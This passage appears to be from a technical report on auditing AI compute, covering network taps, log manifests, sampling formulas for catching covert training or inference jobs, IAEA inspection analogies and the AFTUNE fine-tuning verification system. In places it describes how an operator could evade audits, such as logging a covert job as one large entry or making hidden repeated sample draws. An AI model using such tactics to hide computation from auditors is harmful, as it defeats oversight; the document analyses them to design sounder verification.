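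The operator keeps a manifest, a list that maps the hashes to meaningful units of work. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, each hash covers 150 packets, each packet carries one token, and two prompts produce answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers the whole first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second, and the next hash starts with the remaining 40. If the auditor challenges the first hash, the operator looks it up in the manifest and sends both prompts to the facility. The facility generates the answers again, rebuilds the 150 packets and hashes them.

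In Cankaya's design, the operator can keep two versions of the manifest. The private manifest contains the tokens and other detailed evidence, and it goes only to the secure facility. The public manifest contains only broad labels, such as "file download", which the auditor can use to check certain kinds of work more often.

The operator writes the manifest and so decides where each unit begins and ends. This is a serious weakness if the auditor samples the manifest's entries with equal probability. If the operator logged the whole 720 GPU-hour job as one entry among about 719,000, a sample of 3,000 entries would have only a 0.4% chance of including it, instead of the 95% that the auditor expected.

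The auditor can avoid the problem by sampling something the operator doesn't define, such as time. The auditor picks an accelerator and a moment at random, and the operator must open the log entry that covers them. An entry's chance of selection is then proportional to its size. Each draw has a 0.1% chance of landing in the covert job however the operator divided it, and 3,000 draws again have a 95% chance of hitting it at least once.

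With taps, the auditor can also challenge a whole time interval. The operator must then explain every byte that crossed the boundary between, say, 14:05 and 14:06. The agreement sets the rule for grouping packets into hashes, and both parties record when each hash arrives, so the operator controls neither the grouping nor the recorded times. The security of the audit therefore doesn't depend on the labels, which Cankaya describes as "non-load-bearing".

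Challenging intervals takes more recomputation, because an interval has to be long enough to contain complete files and answers, and the facility has to rerun everything in it. One minute on the example's cluster is about 17 GPU-hours. If the covert job ran on all 1,000 accelerators for 43 minutes, the auditor would need to challenge about 3,000 of the month's 43,200 minutes for a 95% chance of catching it, which would take 50,000 GPU-hours to recompute. Smaller perimeters reduce the recomputation. Cankaya suggests that a perimeter for inference could enclose just a few hundred accelerators. With four groups of 250, each with its own tap, the same 3,000 challenges would take 12,500 GPU-hours.

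The reply to the objection is weaker for training, because a training run can occupy a cluster for days while sending little traffic across the boundary. An operator may therefore be able to explain all the traffic in an interval without explaining what most of the accelerators were doing. According to Cankaya, monitoring training requires either a perimeter around the whole training cluster or taps on the much faster networks inside it. The auditor can also combine taps with weight snapshots, which record what is in the accelerators' memory even when no traffic leaves.

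### Storage, retention and installation

Cankaya and colleagues estimated the storage needed for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second. They deliberately assumed a wasteful design in which each token has its own packet and hash, with about 200 bytes of packaging. Over a year, the auditor would have to store 200 petabytes (200 million gigabytes) of hashes, and the operator 1,260 petabytes of readable data. Hard drives for the operator's share would cost about €22.5 million at early 2026 prices, which they estimate is under 1% of the data centre's cost.

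On the same assumptions, the example's 1,000 accelerators would produce about 166 terabytes of hashes and one petabyte of readable data in 30 days. The operator could store its share on drives costing less than €20,000, not counting backups. Using one hash for every 150 packets would reduce the auditor's share to about 1.1 terabytes.

Other kinds of evidence are also manageable at this scale. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that a log of the small programs an accelerator runs would grow by 10 kilobytes a second, or 26 terabytes over the month for all the accelerators in the example. The combined log for 100,000 accelerators working on one job would grow by a gigabyte a second, which is too much to copy to every chip's monitoring device. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 3,000 weight snapshots would take up at most 240 terabytes.

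The operator has to keep the evidence for as long as the auditor may challenge it. Long retention favours the auditor, who can re-examine old records with better software, while the operator can't know today what that software will find. Cankaya (2026), in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, expects that operators could technically store inference traffic and training data indefinitely, but notes that whether this is legal will vary by case. Customers' prompts are often personal data, so an agreement may have to reconcile its retention period with privacy law.

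The record also has to be complete, since a single missing byte changes the hash. Operators don't normally keep the address and control information on each packet, so taps should hash only the contents, or operators will have to start storing that information too. If the traffic was encrypted when the tap hashed it, the operator must also keep the keys.

If confidentiality is the main concern, Petrie and Aarne suggest that logs could stay on site, like an aircraft's black box, and be opened by investigators only after an incident. Auditors could then no longer sample the logs at random, and would lose most of their chance of finding a covert job that caused no visible incident. Petrie and Aarne also suggest releasing logs to regulators after a set delay, when the secrets in them have lost some of their value. This would still allow random sampling but would delay detection.

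Cankaya priced the materials for boundary taps at $885,000 for a data centre with 200,000 GPUs, even allowing for a hundred times the expected traffic. That is about 0.01% of the cost of xAI's Colossus 1, a data centre built from the same kind of equipment for about $9.3 billion. Taps on the internal networks would cost more, at roughly 0.2% to 1.5% of the cost of the data centre, and could record only random samples of the traffic on the fastest links.

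These figures leave out engineering, guards, inspections and the secure facility, which may well cost more than the taps. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept a complete system only if it costs less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

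## How many logged units to check

Once the log is fixed, the auditor must decide how many of its units to check. We assume for now that every logged unit is one GPU-hour and that checking a false unit always reveals that it is false.

### The chance of missing every false unit

Let the log contain N units, of which k are false, and let the auditor draw n different units at random. In the running example, N is 720,000 and k is 720. The first draw lands on a true unit with probability 719,280/720,000. If it does, 719,279 true units remain among 719,999, and so on. The auditor misses the covert job only if every draw lands on a true unit:

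miss chance = (N − k)/N × (N − k − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − k − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

With 3,000 draws this comes to 4.94%.

A simpler formula gives almost the same answer. The hidden share s is k/N, and no factor in the product is larger than 1 − s, because each true unit drawn leaves the false ones slightly more concentrated among the rest. The miss chance is therefore at most (1 − s)ⁿ, which is itself just below e^(−ns). In the example these are 4.97% and 4.98%. The approximation slightly overstates the chance of a miss, which is the safe direction for an auditor. Setting e^(−ns) equal to b, the miss chance that the parties will accept, gives the number of draws:

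n = ln(1/b) / s

| Hidden share | 90% chance of detection | 95% | 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 231 | 300 | 461 |
| 0.1% | 2,303 | 2,996 | 4,606 |
| 0.01% | 23,026 | 29,958 | 46,052 |

Raising the confidence of detecting a covert workload from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more checks, while detecting a workload one-tenth the size takes ten times as many.

The exponential approximation is less accurate when the sample is small and a large share of the blocks are false. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which describes spot checks on a provider's fine-tuning and inference, gives an example in which 100 of 1,000 blocks are false and ten are sampled. The exact chance of detection is about 65%, and the approximation gives 63%.

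A more serious limit applies when very few units are false. If only one is false, the chance of drawing it is n/N, so a 50% chance of finding it requires checking half the log. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026) calculated in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* that a 10% sample of 10,000 items has a 99.5% chance of including at least one bad item if there are fifty, a 65% chance if there are ten and a 10% chance if there is one. Baker and colleagues warn that random sampling in AI training is similarly unlikely to find discrepancies that occur only at rare points in the record. They would add constraints on what counts as a valid record.

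The auditor can also decide separately for each unit whether to check it, which suits a log that keeps growing. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* does this by hashing each job's receipt together with a public random value that appears only after the deadline for logging the receipt. If the hash, read as a fraction between 0 and 1, is below the job's published audit rate, an auditor checks the job. Anyone can repeat the calculation, so nobody can secretly audit less than promised.

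At a rate of 1 in 240, the example log would get about 3,000 checks and a 4.95% chance of a miss, nearly the same as before. The choice of method matters in small logs. Karamuk and colleagues compare the two methods for 100 items, half of them bad, at a 1% rate. Drawing exactly one item finds a bad one 50% of the time, but deciding separately whether to check each item finds one only 39.5% of the time, because it often selects nothing.

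### Earlier spot checks

Computer scientists developed these methods for machines they didn't control. SETI@home, which searched radio-telescope data for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence, sent work to hundreds of thousands of volunteers' computers. *Distributed Execution with Remote Audit* (Monrose, Wyckoff and Rubin, 1999) considered how to audit work done on volunteered machines. *Uncheatable Distributed Computations* (2001) dealt with participants who claim payment for work they haven't done, and its weaker scheme aimed only to make cheating unprofitable. Some volunteers did return wrong answers, according to *Toward practical and unconditional verification of remote computations* (Setty, Blumberg and Walfish).

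A volunteer computing project can guard against sabotage by giving each piece of work to several volunteers and accepting an answer when enough of them agree, but this at least doubles the work. Sarmenta's *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation* compares this method with random spot checks. When a check exposes a saboteur, the system discards all of that volunteer's results and, where possible, bans them. If 5% of volunteers are saboteurs, each volunteer does 50 pieces of work, and the system checks a tenth of the results, Sarmenta's formula gives an average error rate of at most about 0.4% among accepted results. The checks slow the project by about 11%.

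Sarmenta wanted correct results and could tolerate a few errors, whereas an auditor of AI computation wants to know whether the operator cheated. One confirmed false unit may be enough to show that the operator did.

Cloud storage is a closer parallel. A customer who has stored a large file with a company wants to check, without downloading the file, that the company still has all of it. Ateniese, Burns and colleagues showed in *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession* that if 1% of a file's 10,000 blocks are corrupt, checking 460 blocks at random gives a better than 99% chance of finding at least one corrupt block. A larger file with the same share of corrupt blocks needs about the same number of checks.

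They also found that spot checks work badly when only one or a few blocks are corrupt. They therefore added redundant data, so that the customer can repair a little damage and a server has to corrupt many blocks to cause a real loss. A log of computation has no such redundancy. The closest an auditor can come is to divide the computation into small units, so that a covert job of a given size takes up many of them.

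### What a clean sample shows

If an auditor checks n units and finds nothing wrong, the false share is below about 3/n at 95% confidence. This is the rule of three, and the 3 is ln(20), or 2.996, rounded up. So 3,000 clean checks put the false share below 0.1%. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026), which applies the rule to systems that shortlist relevant items, gives the exact sample size as ln(1/b) / ln(1/(1 − s)), where s is the false share to rule out and b is 1 minus the confidence level. For 0.1% at 95% confidence, that is 2,995 checks.

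The 95% means that if the false share were 0.1% or more, a clean sample would turn up at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the operator is honest, which also depends on what the auditor believed before sampling. Suppose the auditor thought there was a 10% chance that the operator was hiding exactly 0.1% and a 90% chance that it was hiding nothing. A clean sample would reduce the 10% to about 0.6%. If the auditor had started at 50%, a clean sample would reduce that to about 5%.

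The rule applies only if no checks fail. If one of 3,000 checked units is confirmed false, the upper limit rises to about 0.16%, though the auditor would probably care more about that unit than about the limit.

An auditor who makes several claims at once needs larger samples, because each claim has its own chance of being wrong. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* handles this by dividing the accepted chance of error among the claims. To state with 95% confidence that all ten sites are below 0.1%, the auditor would allow a 0.5% chance of error per site and check 5,299 units at each, instead of the 2,996 needed for a single site.

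Deterrence can take far fewer checks. The operator in the earlier example would gain $200 million from a covert job and lose $1 billion if exposed, so the chance of detection had to exceed 20%. At a hidden share of 0.1%, that takes 224 checks. Karamuk and colleagues assume instead that an operator that is caught doesn't keep the gain. The chance of detection must then be at least gain / (gain + loss), which is 17% here and takes 183 checks. But 224 clean checks only put the false share below 1.3%, so a sample that small would hardly reassure a rival state, though it might deter a company that weighs costs and benefits.

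### Cankaya's estimate for a large fleet

Cankaya applied the rule of three to zero-knowledge proofs, which let an operator prove cryptographically that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the data. These proofs are slow to produce. zkLLM, the published system on which the estimate is based, took 803 seconds on one A100 accelerator to prove one forward pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, one accelerator produces about 108 proofs a day.

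In the 200,000-GPU fleet described earlier, 100 GPUs set aside for proving would make about 11,000 proofs a day, or one for every 1.6 million requests. If no proof fails, then with 95% confidence, fewer than 0.028% of that day's requests were logged falsely.

Cankaya also estimated the proving time for a model a hundred times larger. Proving time in zkLLM grew roughly with the square root of model size, so each proof would take ten times as long if that trend continued.

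| GPUs making proofs | Share of fleet | Upper limit on false requests, 13 billion weights | Upper limit, model 100 times larger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0005% | 2.7% | – |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.28% | 2.7% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 0.028% | 0.28% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.0028% | 0.028% |
| 10,000 | 5% | – | 0.0028% |

These limits apply to the share of requests, not the share of computation. At 17 billion requests a day, 0.028% is nearly 5 million. If those requests are of average size, they take about 1,300 GPU-hours a day, almost twice the covert job in the running example. If each takes a thousand times as much computation as an honest request, they make up about 22% of the fleet's work. A clean day in the estimate is therefore weak evidence against hidden computation unless the auditor can also limit the size of a request or draw requests in proportion to their size.

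### Does the work grow with the fleet?

Cankaya says that the computation needed for a given limit on false reports "does not scale with the amount of monitored compute". This is true if the target is a fixed share, because the number of checks, ln(1/b)/s, does not depend on N. If the target is a workload of fixed size, its share shrinks as the fleet grows, and the number of checks rises in proportion to the fleet's size.

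| Accelerators | GPU-hours in 30 days | Checks to catch a 0.1% share | Checks to catch 720 GPU-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 720,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 7.2 million | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 200,000 | 144 million | 3,000 | 600,000 |

All the figures assume a 95% chance of detection. Substituting k/N for s in the formula shows that the auditor must check a fraction ln(1/b)/k of the log. With 720 false units, that is about 0.4%, whatever the size of the fleet. Rerunning 3,000 GPU-hours a month would take about four accelerators running full-time, and rerunning 600,000 GPU-hours would take more than 800.

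A rule meant to prevent a dangerous model needs a fixed amount of computation as its target, because a covert model's capabilities depend on how much computation went into it, not on the size of the rest of the fleet. The number of checks therefore has to grow with the fleet, but the audit can still be small if the target is large. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP is about 5% of what 200,000 accelerators can do in a month, and 60 checks have a 95% chance of finding it. In a fleet ten times larger, the same chance would require 600 checks.

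### Shavit's equation for inspecting chips

Shavit calculated how many chips, rather than log entries, an inspector would need to examine. An inspector who finds a single weight snapshot from a forbidden run can prove the violation. The number of chips to inspect in each period is

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H/aTC) × (1 − e^(−f·Tₘ))) × Tₘ/T

| Term | Meaning | Value for "Chinchilla-280B" |
| --- | --- | --- |
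| p | Required chance of detection | 0.9 |
| H | Size of the training run | 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| a | FLOP one chip can do in a day | 8.64 × 10¹⁹ (an H100 at full 16-bit speed) |
| T | Length of the run | 365 days |
| C | Chips the operator owns | 100,000 |
| f | Snapshots per chip per day, on average | 0.1 |
| Tₘ | Length of an inspection period | 30 days |

Chinchilla-280B is a hypothetical model with 280 billion weights, and its training requirement was a projection. The calculation goes as follows:

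1. H/a is about 115,000 chip-days, so a run that lasts a year needs at least 314 chips.
2. Dividing by C, a randomly chosen chip has a 0.314% chance of being one of them.
3. A chip used for 30 days has a 1 − e⁻³, or 95%, chance of holding at least one snapshot. The chance that an inspected chip is both involved and incriminating is therefore 0.298%.
4. ln(0.1) / ln(1 − 0.00298) is 771, the number of inspections needed over the whole run.
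5. Tₘ/T spreads these over the year, which gives about 63 inspections in each 30-day period.

For an operator with ten million chips, the same steps give about 77,200 inspections a year. Inspectors examine 0.77% of the chips in both cases because Shavit's target is a run of fixed size. Shavit and Cankaya use the same statistics and reach opposite conclusions about scale only because Shavit fixes the size of the workload, while Cankaya fixes its share of the total.

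The chance of detection depends little on the operator's schedule. Shavit found that stretching a run to as much as 100 times its length, on proportionally fewer chips, lowered this chance by less than 5%. Using more chips for less time never lowers it, because the same number of snapshots is spread over more chips.

Shavit's figures date from 2023. For the 200,000 chips in Cankaya's 2026 reference fleet, the equation gives about 1,540 inspections a year. Faster chips also increase the number, because a run of a given size needs fewer chips. Tripling chip speed raises the 77,200 to the 232,000 that Shavit used to estimate the size of an inspectorate.

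Shavit also made the conservative assumption that every chip runs at peak speed. At 40% utilisation, the run would need 785 chips instead of 314, and about 308 inspections a year would be enough for a total of 100,000 chips.

The equation is inaccurate for small jobs. The covert job in the running example occupies one chip out of 1,000 for a month. By the equation, a 95% chance of detection requires about 3,150 inspections, more than three times the number of chips. The equation is based on independent draws from all the chips, so the same chip can be drawn more than once. This is a good approximation only if the inspector examines a small share of the chips. If each chip is inspected at most once, inspecting m of the 1,000 chips gives a detection chance of m/1,000 × 95%, so a 95% chance requires inspecting all of them.

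### Drawing in proportion to computation

Real log entries differ in size, and drawing an accelerator and a moment at random, as described earlier, selects them in proportion to their size. Financial auditors do much the same with invoices in monetary-unit sampling. They treat each dollar in the accounts as a separate unit, draw dollars at random and examine the invoice containing each one. A $10,000 invoice is then a hundred times as likely to be selected as a $100 one, and a clean sample puts an upper bound on the share of money that is misstated rather than the share of invoices.

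In an audit of computation, the GPU-hour replaces the dollar as the sampling unit. Suppose the example's log consists of 360,000 entries of one GPU-hour and 1,000 entries of 360 GPU-hours, and the covert job makes up two of the large entries. If the auditor draws 3,000 entries with equal probability, the chance of catching the job is 1.7%. If the auditor draws 3,000 GPU-hours instead, the chance is 95%.

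Drawing by size gives the auditor better odds but requires more computation. The 3,000 drawn GPU-hours would fall in about 780 of the large entries, and rerunning those entries in full would take 280,000 GPU-hours, or 39% of the month's computation. Drawing by size is therefore practical only if the auditor can check part of a large entry or the operator logs its work in smaller units.

Weighting entries by their logged sizes would be unsafe. If work that took a hundred GPU-hours is logged as one, its chance of selection is a hundred times too low. Sampling entries by time avoids this problem.

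Financial auditors often sample dollars at a fixed interval after a random start. For 3,000 draws from 720,000 GPU-hours, the interval is 240, and every entry of at least 240 GPU-hours is certain to be sampled. A fixed interval can give a misleading sample if the log has a repeating pattern, so it is safer to draw one GPU-hour at random from each block of 240. The chance of missing every false GPU-hour is then never higher than with 3,000 independent draws. To get that chance, multiply together the fraction of true GPU-hours in each block. The product is largest when the false GPU-hours are spread evenly among the blocks, and it then equals the chance for independent draws.

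### Stratified draws

Drawing separately from each block is a simple form of stratified sampling, in which the auditor divides the log into groups, such as sites, weeks or kinds of work, and draws from every one. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) suggests stratifying by organisational unit for a different purpose, to track whether people still understand the research that AI does for them. It also proposes giving auditors wide discretion over what to examine, but keeping part of the sample random or stratified so that results are comparable over time.

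An auditor may want to check some groups of logged work at a higher rate than others. Suppose research jobs account for 10% of the example's log and customer requests for 90%. If the auditor samples each group in proportion to its size, 300 of the 3,000 checks go to research. A covert job of 720 GPU-hours logged as research would make up 1% of that group, and the 300 checks would have a 95% chance of finding it. If the job were logged as customer requests, it would make up 0.11% of that group, and the other 2,700 checks would also have a 95% chance of finding it.

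If the auditor suspects the research jobs and moves to 1,500 checks in each group, it is almost certain to find a covert job hidden among the research jobs, but its chance of finding one hidden among the customer requests falls to 81%. An operator may learn or guess how the auditor divides its checks, so the auditor can promise only the lower figure. The auditor should keep its full proportional sample and add checks where it has reasons for suspicion.

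### Repeated audits

Spreading the same number of checks over more frequent audits doesn't change the overall chance of detecting a covert job, but can detect it sooner. If the job runs evenly through the month, 100 checks a day have about a 9.5% chance of exposing it on any one day and a better than even chance by the end of the first week. Over the whole month the chance is 95%, the same as with 3,000 checks at the end.

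The longer the covert work continues, the fewer checks the auditor needs to make each month. If an operator hides 0.1% of its computation every month for a year, an auditor making 250 checks a month has a 22% chance of detecting it in any given month and a 95% chance over the year.

Auditing later months won't expose a job that ran only once. To find it, the auditor has to sample the old log again. A second sample of 3,000 would reduce the chance of missing it from 5% to about 0.25%, provided the operator still has the evidence.

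Repeated sampling should help only the auditor, so an agreement has to allow only one draw for each fixed log. Karamuk and colleagues consider a dataset of 1,000 items, ten of them bad, and a sample of 100. A single draw misses all ten bad items 35% of the time. If the data holder could make five hidden attempts and present the best, the chance of missing all ten would rise to 88%. Their protocol enforces the one-draw limit by registering each dataset with several independent servers under a name agreed in advance. Any server that follows the rules refuses a second version under the same name.

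### When checks can miss

So far, checking a false unit has always exposed it. If it does so only with probability q, the check sensitivity, then each draw exposes the covert job with probability s × q, and the number of draws becomes

n = ln(1/b) / (sq)

For a 95% chance of detection when 0.1% of units are false, as in the example, the auditor needs 3,154 checks at a sensitivity of 95%, 5,992 at 50% and 29,958 at 10%. Shavit's equation already contains a factor of this kind, the 95% chance that a chip used in the run holds a snapshot. A check with moderate sensitivity can be the better choice if it uses little compute. If it catches half of all false units with a tenth of the compute of a full recomputation, the auditor needs twice as many checks but uses a fifth as much compute in total.

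The formula assumes that each check succeeds or fails independently. A sensitivity of 50% could instead mean that the check exposes every case of one kind of false description and none of another. If the covert job uses the second kind, q is zero and no sample is large enough. An average sensitivity over mixed test cases can hide this, so the auditor should measure q separately for each kind of false description and plan for the lowest value. Larger samples also produce more false alarms. If one honest unit in 10,000 fails its check, a sample of 30,000 will contain about three false alarms.

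## How large a logged unit should be

The 3,000 checks in the running example take 3,000 GPU-hours because each logged unit is one GPU-hour. If the operator divided the same log into larger or smaller units, the auditor would need about the same number of checks, but each check would use a different amount of compute. The table gives the figures for a 95% chance of catching the covert job, assuming that the job fills whole units and that checking a false unit always exposes it.

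| Logged unit | Units in the log | False units | Checks needed | GPU-hours to recompute | Share of the month's computation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One accelerator for 30 days | 1,000 | 1 | 950 | 684,000 | 95% |
| Three GPU-days | 10,000 | 10 | 2,590 | 186,000 | 26% |
| GPU-day | 30,000 | 30 | 2,850 | 68,400 | 9.5% |
| GPU-hour | 720,000 | 720 | 2,990 | 2,990 | 0.4% |
| GPU-minute | 43.2 million | 43,200 | 2,996 | 50 | 0.007% |

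In every row, 0.1% of the units are false, and the number of checks depends mainly on that share. Logging in GPU-minutes instead of GPU-days adds about 150 checks but cuts the recomputation by a factor of more than 1,000.

Sampling fails in the top row because the whole covert job fits inside one unit. To have a 95% chance of drawing that unit, an auditor has to check 95% of the log, which is almost as much work as rerunning the entire month.

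The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, uses a formula that covers both situations. Its inspectors check containers of nuclear material against the operator's records, and the number they check is

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), where D = M/x

N is the number of containers, and β is the accepted chance of a miss. M is the amount of missing material that inspectors must be able to detect, and x is the average amount in a container. D, rounded up, is therefore the number of containers someone would have to empty to obtain M.

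In an audit of computation, the unit size u takes the place of x, the covert workload h takes the place of M, and the miss chance b takes the place of β. Multiplying the number of checks by the unit size then gives the share of all computation that the auditor has to rerun:

share rerun = 1 − b^(u/h)

The fraction of computation an audit must recompute to have a given chance of detecting a covert workload depends only on the size of a logged unit, u, relative to the size of that workload, h. For small units and a 95% chance of detection, the fraction is about 3u/h. To keep recomputation below 1% of the total, units should therefore be no larger than about 1/300 of the smallest workload the audit must catch, which is 2.4 GPU-hours for a 720 GPU-hour workload.

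An older IAEA manual on safeguards statistics has a worked example from a uranium fuel plant. One group consists of 12,000 items of 20 kg each and another of 47,760 items of 5 kg each, so both contain about 240 tonnes. To have a 95% chance of noticing that 1,500 kg is missing from either group, inspectors would check 470 items in the first and 475 in the second, nearly the same number even though the second group's items are a quarter of the size.

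The manual also shows that if inspectors plan each group's sample this way, the overall chance of failing to detect the missing 1,500 kg stays at or below about 5%, however it is divided among the groups. An operator could therefore log training in GPU-hours and inference in individual requests, and the auditor could still promise one detection rate for both.

These calculations assume that all items in a group are the same size. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans* considers items of different sizes and models someone who empties as few of them as possible. In a log of computation, someone could similarly hide a workload in fewer units if some units are much larger than average. The agreement should therefore set a maximum unit size, and the auditor should use that maximum in the formula.

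Smaller units help only against false work that takes up computation. The rare discrepancies in training records that Baker and colleagues warn about may appear in only one unit, however finely the operator divides the record.

### Units that are only slightly false

A false unit may be only partly false. The IAEA distinguishes three levels of defect. In a gross defect, all or most of an item's declared material is missing. In a partial defect, some fraction of the material remains, and in a bias defect, only a small fraction is missing.

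A covert job of a given size must be spread over more units if each unit contains less false work. If the job takes up a fifth of each affected GPU-hour, it affects 3,600 units, and about 600 checks have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of them. If it takes up 1% of each, it affects 72,000 units, and 30 checks are enough for a 95% chance. But drawing a unit that is 1% false helps only if the check can detect a 1% discrepancy.

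The IAEA manual addresses this with more than one instrument. Its example with 20 kg items assumes that a quick test detects a loss only if more than 20% of the item is missing. Somebody who wants to avoid detection by this test can take at most 4 kg from each item, so collecting 1,500 kg means tampering with at least 375 items. Inspectors then need to measure only 96 items with a more precise instrument, in addition to the 470 quick tests. The general rule in the IAEA glossary is to spread the sample over several methods and use the most precise one as little as possible.

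A logged unit can be slightly false in two ways. First, a few of its requests can be false while the rest are true. A GPU-hour contains roughly 3,500 average requests at the rate in Cankaya's reference fleet, and the auditor can rerun a random sample of them. If a fifth of the requests are false, a sample of 36 will include none of the false ones only 0.03% of the time. Rerunning 36 requests from each of 2,990 GPU-hours takes about 30 GPU-hours, if the facility can rerun requests as efficiently as the operator ran them. This method amounts to using smaller units, and it works only if the operator can open each request separately.

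Sometimes every result in a logged unit is slightly wrong, for example because the operator ran a compressed copy of the declared model. Smaller units don't make this easier to detect, since all of them are equally wrong. The auditor needs a more exact comparison, and its precision is limited by how closely two honest runs agree.

### The cost of finer logs

Smaller units reduce recomputation, but each extra unit adds logging overhead. The following estimate combines the sampling formula with three simple overhead terms. It is an illustrative derivation, not a published result.

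total cost = (ln(1/b)/s) × (c + ru) + Wg/u

| Term | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| W | Total work in the log |
| u | Size of a logged unit |
| s | Hidden share, so that h = sW is the size of the covert workload |
| b | Accepted chance of a miss |
| c | Fixed cost of a check, such as fetching the evidence and loading the model |
| r | Cost of recomputing a given amount of work |
| g | Cost of logging one unit, whatever its size |

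The first part of the formula is the cost of checking, which grows with unit size. The second is the cost of logging, which shrinks. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives the cheapest unit size:

best u = √(hg / (r ln(1/b)))

Suppose that logging a unit takes one second of accelerator time and that recomputation takes as long as the original work. For the covert job of 720 GPU-hours, the best unit size is then about 15 GPU-minutes. The operator uses about 770 GPU-hours a month for logging, and the auditor uses the same amount for recomputation. The combined total would be about 3,200 GPU-hours with GPU-hour units, nearly all for recomputation, and about 12,000 with GPU-minute units, nearly all for logging.

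The best unit size does not depend on the total amount of work, W. A fleet of 200,000 accelerators should use the same unit size as the cluster of 1,000 if the covert workload to be caught is the same. The fixed overhead c doesn't affect the best size either, because the number of checks hardly depends on unit size. The best size changes slowly because it is proportional to the square root of the covert workload's size. If the audit had to catch a job a hundredth as large, the best unit would be a tenth as large, or about 93 seconds.

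The formula assumes that units are equal in size and much smaller than the covert job, that false units are entirely false, and that checking a false unit always exposes it. It also adds up both parties' costs as if one party paid them. In practice the operator would probably pay for most of the logging and the auditor for most of the recomputation, so the auditor has a reason to ask for smaller units than the formula gives, and the operator to offer larger ones.

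### AFTUNE: blocks of layers and training steps

Researchers have measured this overhead for training. *Trusting What You Cannot See* describes AFTUNE, a system that lets a customer check whether a cloud provider fine-tuned a model as agreed.

A model's weights form a stack of layers, each of which passes its results to the next, and training changes the weights in a series of steps. AFTUNE divides a training run into blocks, each covering a few neighbouring layers over a few consecutive steps. A 4 × 8 block, for example, covers four layers for eight steps.

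The provider records only the values that cross the edges of a block. Between layers, these are the activations (results passed up through the model) and the gradients (corrections passed back down). Between groups of steps, they are the weights and the optimizer's state, a running memory that some training methods use. These values determine everything inside the block, so the customer can have one block rerun without rerunning the rest.

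AFTUNE follows the commit-then-sample order. The provider sends hashes of these values to the customer during training, and the customer picks blocks at random afterwards. A trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that the provider can't read or alter, replaces the secure facility and reruns each chosen block.

The provider supplies the hashes, so a single block could in principle be consistent and still have false inputs. AFTUNE addresses this by using each block's outputs as the next block's inputs, in a chain that leads back to the original model and the customer's own data, for which the customer has independent hashes.

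If the customer checks a fraction π of the blocks and k blocks are false, the chance of detection is about 1 − (1 − π)^k. This is the earlier sampling formula with the number of false units written out. If π is fixed, smaller blocks increase k, and therefore the chance of detection, while the amount of recomputation stays the same.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* applies the formula to fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion weights, on 2,048 examples. For each kind of false description, it gives the minimum number of blocks that would differ from an honest run.

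| What is false | Blocks checked | Detection with 4 × 8 blocks | Detection with smaller blocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half of the training steps never ran | 5% | 99.3% | – |
| A quarter of the steps never ran | 5% | 87.3% | – |
| A tenth of the training data | 20% | 35.9% | 59.0% (4 × 4) |
| A tenth of the training data, checking input blocks only | 10% | 97.8% | 99.9% (4 × 4) |
| All layers, at one step | 20% | 87.3% | 98.0% (2 × 8) |
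| Three quarters of the layers, at one step | 20% | 79.6% | 94.9% (2 × 8) |
| A fifth of the weights, at one step | 30% | 51.4% | 76.3% (2 × 8) |
| A tenth of the weights, at one step | 50% | 50.0% | 74.9% (2 × 8) |

The last row is the clearest example. With four layers per block, the altered weights fit into one block, and a customer who reruns half of the training has a 50% chance of finding them. With two layers per block, the altered weights take up two blocks, and the customer's chance rises to about 75% for the same amount of recomputation.

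Skipped steps are much easier to find because they falsify every block that covers them. This case is closest to the covert job in the running example, since skipping work frees a large amount of computation for something else.

False training data appears only where data enters the model, so the customer does better to check the blocks that contain the first layers. This saves less than it appears to, because the run has only 16 such blocks and a detection rate of 97.8% requires checking about 13 of them. The 10% figure must therefore refer to all the blocks in the run. In a second example, 1,401 false examples are spread over at least 22 groups of steps, and checking a tenth of the relevant input blocks has a 90% chance of finding at least one.

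These rates come from the formula and assume that checking a false block exposes it. The overheads below are measurements for Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion weights.

| Block size (layers × steps) | Slowdown of training | Storage | Time to check one block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 × 16 | 11% | 179 GB | 122 seconds |
| 4 × 8 | 17% | 206 GB | 78 seconds |
| 2 × 4 | 28% | 304 GB | 30 seconds |

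The smallest blocks contain an eighth as much work as the largest, but checking one takes about a quarter as long because of overhead. A rough estimate from the three measurements is a fixed time of about 4 seconds per check, plus 7 seconds to load each layer and 1.4 seconds to rerun a layer for one step. Recomputation takes only about 11 of the 30 seconds needed to check the smallest block.

The fit can't be tested because it has three unknowns and only three measurements. The same calculation for Llama-3.1-8B gives a fixed overhead of about 8 seconds. AFTUNE can also check inference, where a block is a group of layers in a single request. The fixed overhead for inference is about 14 seconds for Qwen3-14B and 4 for Llama. A fixed overhead between 4 and 14 seconds per check seems plausible for this system. For 3,000 checks, that adds up to at most 12 hours of processor time, which is small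 compared with 3,000 GPU-hours of recomputation but large compared with rerunning 3,000 one-second requests.

The logging overhead g is harder to estimate. Going from the largest blocks to the smallest made about eight times as many blocks but increased the slowdown only by a factor of about 2.4, so part of the overhead doesn't depend on the number of blocks. The extra blocks added about 18 seconds, or roughly 0.03 seconds each, to a training run that takes 115 seconds without AFTUNE.

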